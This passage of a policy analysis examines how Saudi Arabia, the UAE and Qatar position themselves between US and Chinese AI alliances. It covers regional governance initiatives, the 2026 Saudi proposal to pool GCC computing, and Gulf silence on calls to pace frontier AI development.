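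Press reports name Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia among the members (The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*). Iran and Vietnam were among those that signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026). Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar do not appear in these accounts, though only the treaty's full list of parties could rule them out. The timing would have been very bad for the UAE, because the signing came six days after Washington gave it better export status and Iran was about to join.

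The Gulf's ties to China are stronger in business than in diplomacy. Saudi Arabia's best Arabic model comes from MiniMax, and the driving systems in Gulf robotaxis come from Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai. The UAE also has an important political tie through BRICS, the group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The UAE joined in 2024, so it was part of the group's 2025 statement that the UN should lead the global governance of AI. The US government has opposed giving the UN that role.

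European ties cause less friction. The EU joined Pax Silica in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), so a Gulf state can work with the EU and the United States in the same group. In February 2025, the UAE agreed to fund a one-gigawatt AI campus in France, days before it signed the Paris statement. But none of the three states has signed the Council of Europe's legally binding convention on AI, human rights and democracy, which opened for signature in 2024. Its requirements would be hard to reconcile with the way Gulf police use surveillance.

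### Adopted texts and proposals in the region

The Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) brings together Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman. It sets common technical standards for cars, but has nothing similar for AI. Most regional AI texts are statements of principle:

| Initiative | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GCC manual on the ethics of AI use | Issued; Bahrain adopted it in 2025 | Guidance |
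| Riyadh AI Call for Action | Adopted in September 2022 | Shared aims, no penalty |
| Riyadh Charter on AI for the Islamic World | Launched in September 2024 | Ethical principles |
| Shared Gulf network and pooled computing | Saudi proposal, October 2026 | None yet |

The Call for Action comes from the Digital Cooperation Organization, which Saudi Arabia helped to found in 2020 and hosts in Riyadh. Its members at the time included Nigeria, Pakistan, Rwanda and Djibouti as well as several Gulf states, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Digital Cooperation Organization Adopts Riyadh AI Declaration*. Because Qatar is a member but the UAE is not, the Call is better evidence of Saudi influence in Africa and Asia than of Gulf unity.

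The newest and most practical idea came on 18 October 2026, when the Saudi communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, proposed to his GCC counterparts that they link their digital networks and pool their computing power, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia urges GCC to integrate digital networks, computing power* (2026). In support, he cited the growth of the kingdom's data-centre capacity from 68 megawatts in 2021 to more than 467 in 2026. The proposal concerns infrastructure and would not give the six states a common AI law. The ministers have not announced that they accepted it.

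The war with Iran is a better reason for the proposal than competitiveness. A bank in Abu Dhabi with a live copy of its systems on the Saudi Red Sea coast would have been much better protected against the strikes on Amazon's data centres, though it would first have needed permission to keep customers' data abroad.

Pooling would also make every shared machine subject to American rules. If a Kuwaiti company rented chips from both Humain and G42, each operator would have to check who owned the company, and the United States may have set the two operators different conditions. A common customer check that BIS accepted in all six states would be useful regional regulation, and far easier to agree on than a general AI law.

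Qatari officials might still hesitate to keep essential services on Saudi computers, because Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain cut off Qatar's land, sea and air links from 2017 to 2021.

### What officials say

The UAE adjusts its message to its audience. In New Delhi in February 2026, Al Olama described the country's role as "building bridges of cooperation and dialogue among nations", in Aletihad's paraphrase. In July 2026, Jawaher Almheiri, the UAE's commercial attaché in Washington, wrote in *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* that, in AI, the UAE "is all in on the United States". The statements can both be true, because the minister was talking about diplomacy and the attaché about chips and investment. But a Chinese official who read the second might doubt the UAE's neutrality.

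In *Qatar and the United States Sign the “Pax Silica” Declaration*, Qatar's Ministry of Commerce and Industry calls the country a "trusted partner in global advanced technology alliances" and lists expected benefits in semiconductors, computing and cyber security. The announcement treats Pax Silica mainly as economic policy.

Saudi officials talk more about leading. SDAIA's spokesman says the kingdom now helps to write the rules for AI, and Alswaha wants the kingdom at the centre of a Gulf-wide network. The three countries are closer together on national control. Each wants computers on its own soil and models in Arabic, and none has offered to let an international body inspect the computers or the models.

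Frontier safety gets far less attention than investment. Emirati statements regularly promise "responsible" or "trusted" AI, but these words could describe a model that makes fair loan decisions or one that refuses to help build a biological weapon. The clearest Saudi and Emirati position on catastrophic risk is still the 2024 Seoul statement, and Qatar has no comparable one.

None of the three governments appears to have taken a public position on the 2026 calls to slow frontier development. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on ways to pace automated AI research. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown.

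Gulf governments have reasons to stay quiet about a pause in training frontier models. Their funds own shares in the companies that would slow down, and fewer large training runs could mean fewer tenants for the next four gigawatts of data center capacity in Abu Dhabi. But a pause could also help them, since it would give MBZUAI and Humain time to catch up, and customers would still need computers to run models that are already trained.

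The positions of Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar matter more than those of most other countries without a frontier developer. An agreement to limit training would need the cooperation of every state with enough chips for a large training run, because developers could otherwise move the work to a state that hadn't joined. The first phase of Stargate UAE alone will give the UAE enough chips, so the United States would need the UAE's help to enforce any such limit it negotiated.

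### Partner, hedger or spokesman?

Of the three states, Qatar has the signing record closest to that of a loyal American partner. It has signed every US-led text and no summit text that Washington rejected. However, its small diplomatic service may simply have focused on the texts most likely to help it obtain chips. Its chip agreement came eight days after it signed the San Francisco Declaration, and rewards that large make its signatures weaker evidence of loyalty.

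The UAE has given up more, since G42's break with Huawei cost money and strained a relationship with China. But the UAE also belongs to BRICS, signed the Paris statement when the United States did not, and abstained in a vote on autonomous weapons when the United States voted yes. It seems to follow the United States where American technology is at stake and to keep its freedom elsewhere. It is hedging, but it leans toward the United States because no Chinese supplier could replace the American chips it would otherwise lose.

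Saudi Arabia is the clearest hedger of the three. It buys American chips, commissions a Chinese model and has not joined Pax Silica or, as far as is known, WAICO. This lets it bargain with each side, but that position may not last if the US government starts to reserve its best export terms for Pax Silica members.

The United States also talks to its rivals. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) noted that the San Francisco Declaration came four days before President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. A Gulf ruler who cut all ties with China to please one American administration could find the break pointless after the next deal between the great powers.

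The Gulf states' claim to speak for countries without computing power has some support. The UAE promised $1 billion in November 2025 for AI projects in Africa, and says it wants to build capacity in developing countries. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* refers to a "trusted and inclusive global AI ecosystem". Saudi Arabia has brought poorer states into the Digital Cooperation Organization. But countries without computing power are also future customers for Gulf data centres, and buyers and sellers have different interests on price, the most important question.

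Reserving computing capacity for universities in Africa and South Asia before the UAE hosts the 2028 summit would be more convincing than another declaration. At two to three kilowatts per chip, 1% of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts could run roughly 650 to 1,000 advanced chips, at least two and a half times as many as Qatar's researchers had for Fanar 2.0. If the UAE offered that share at cost, the universities could train models of their own, though American rules would still require the UAE to check who used the chips.
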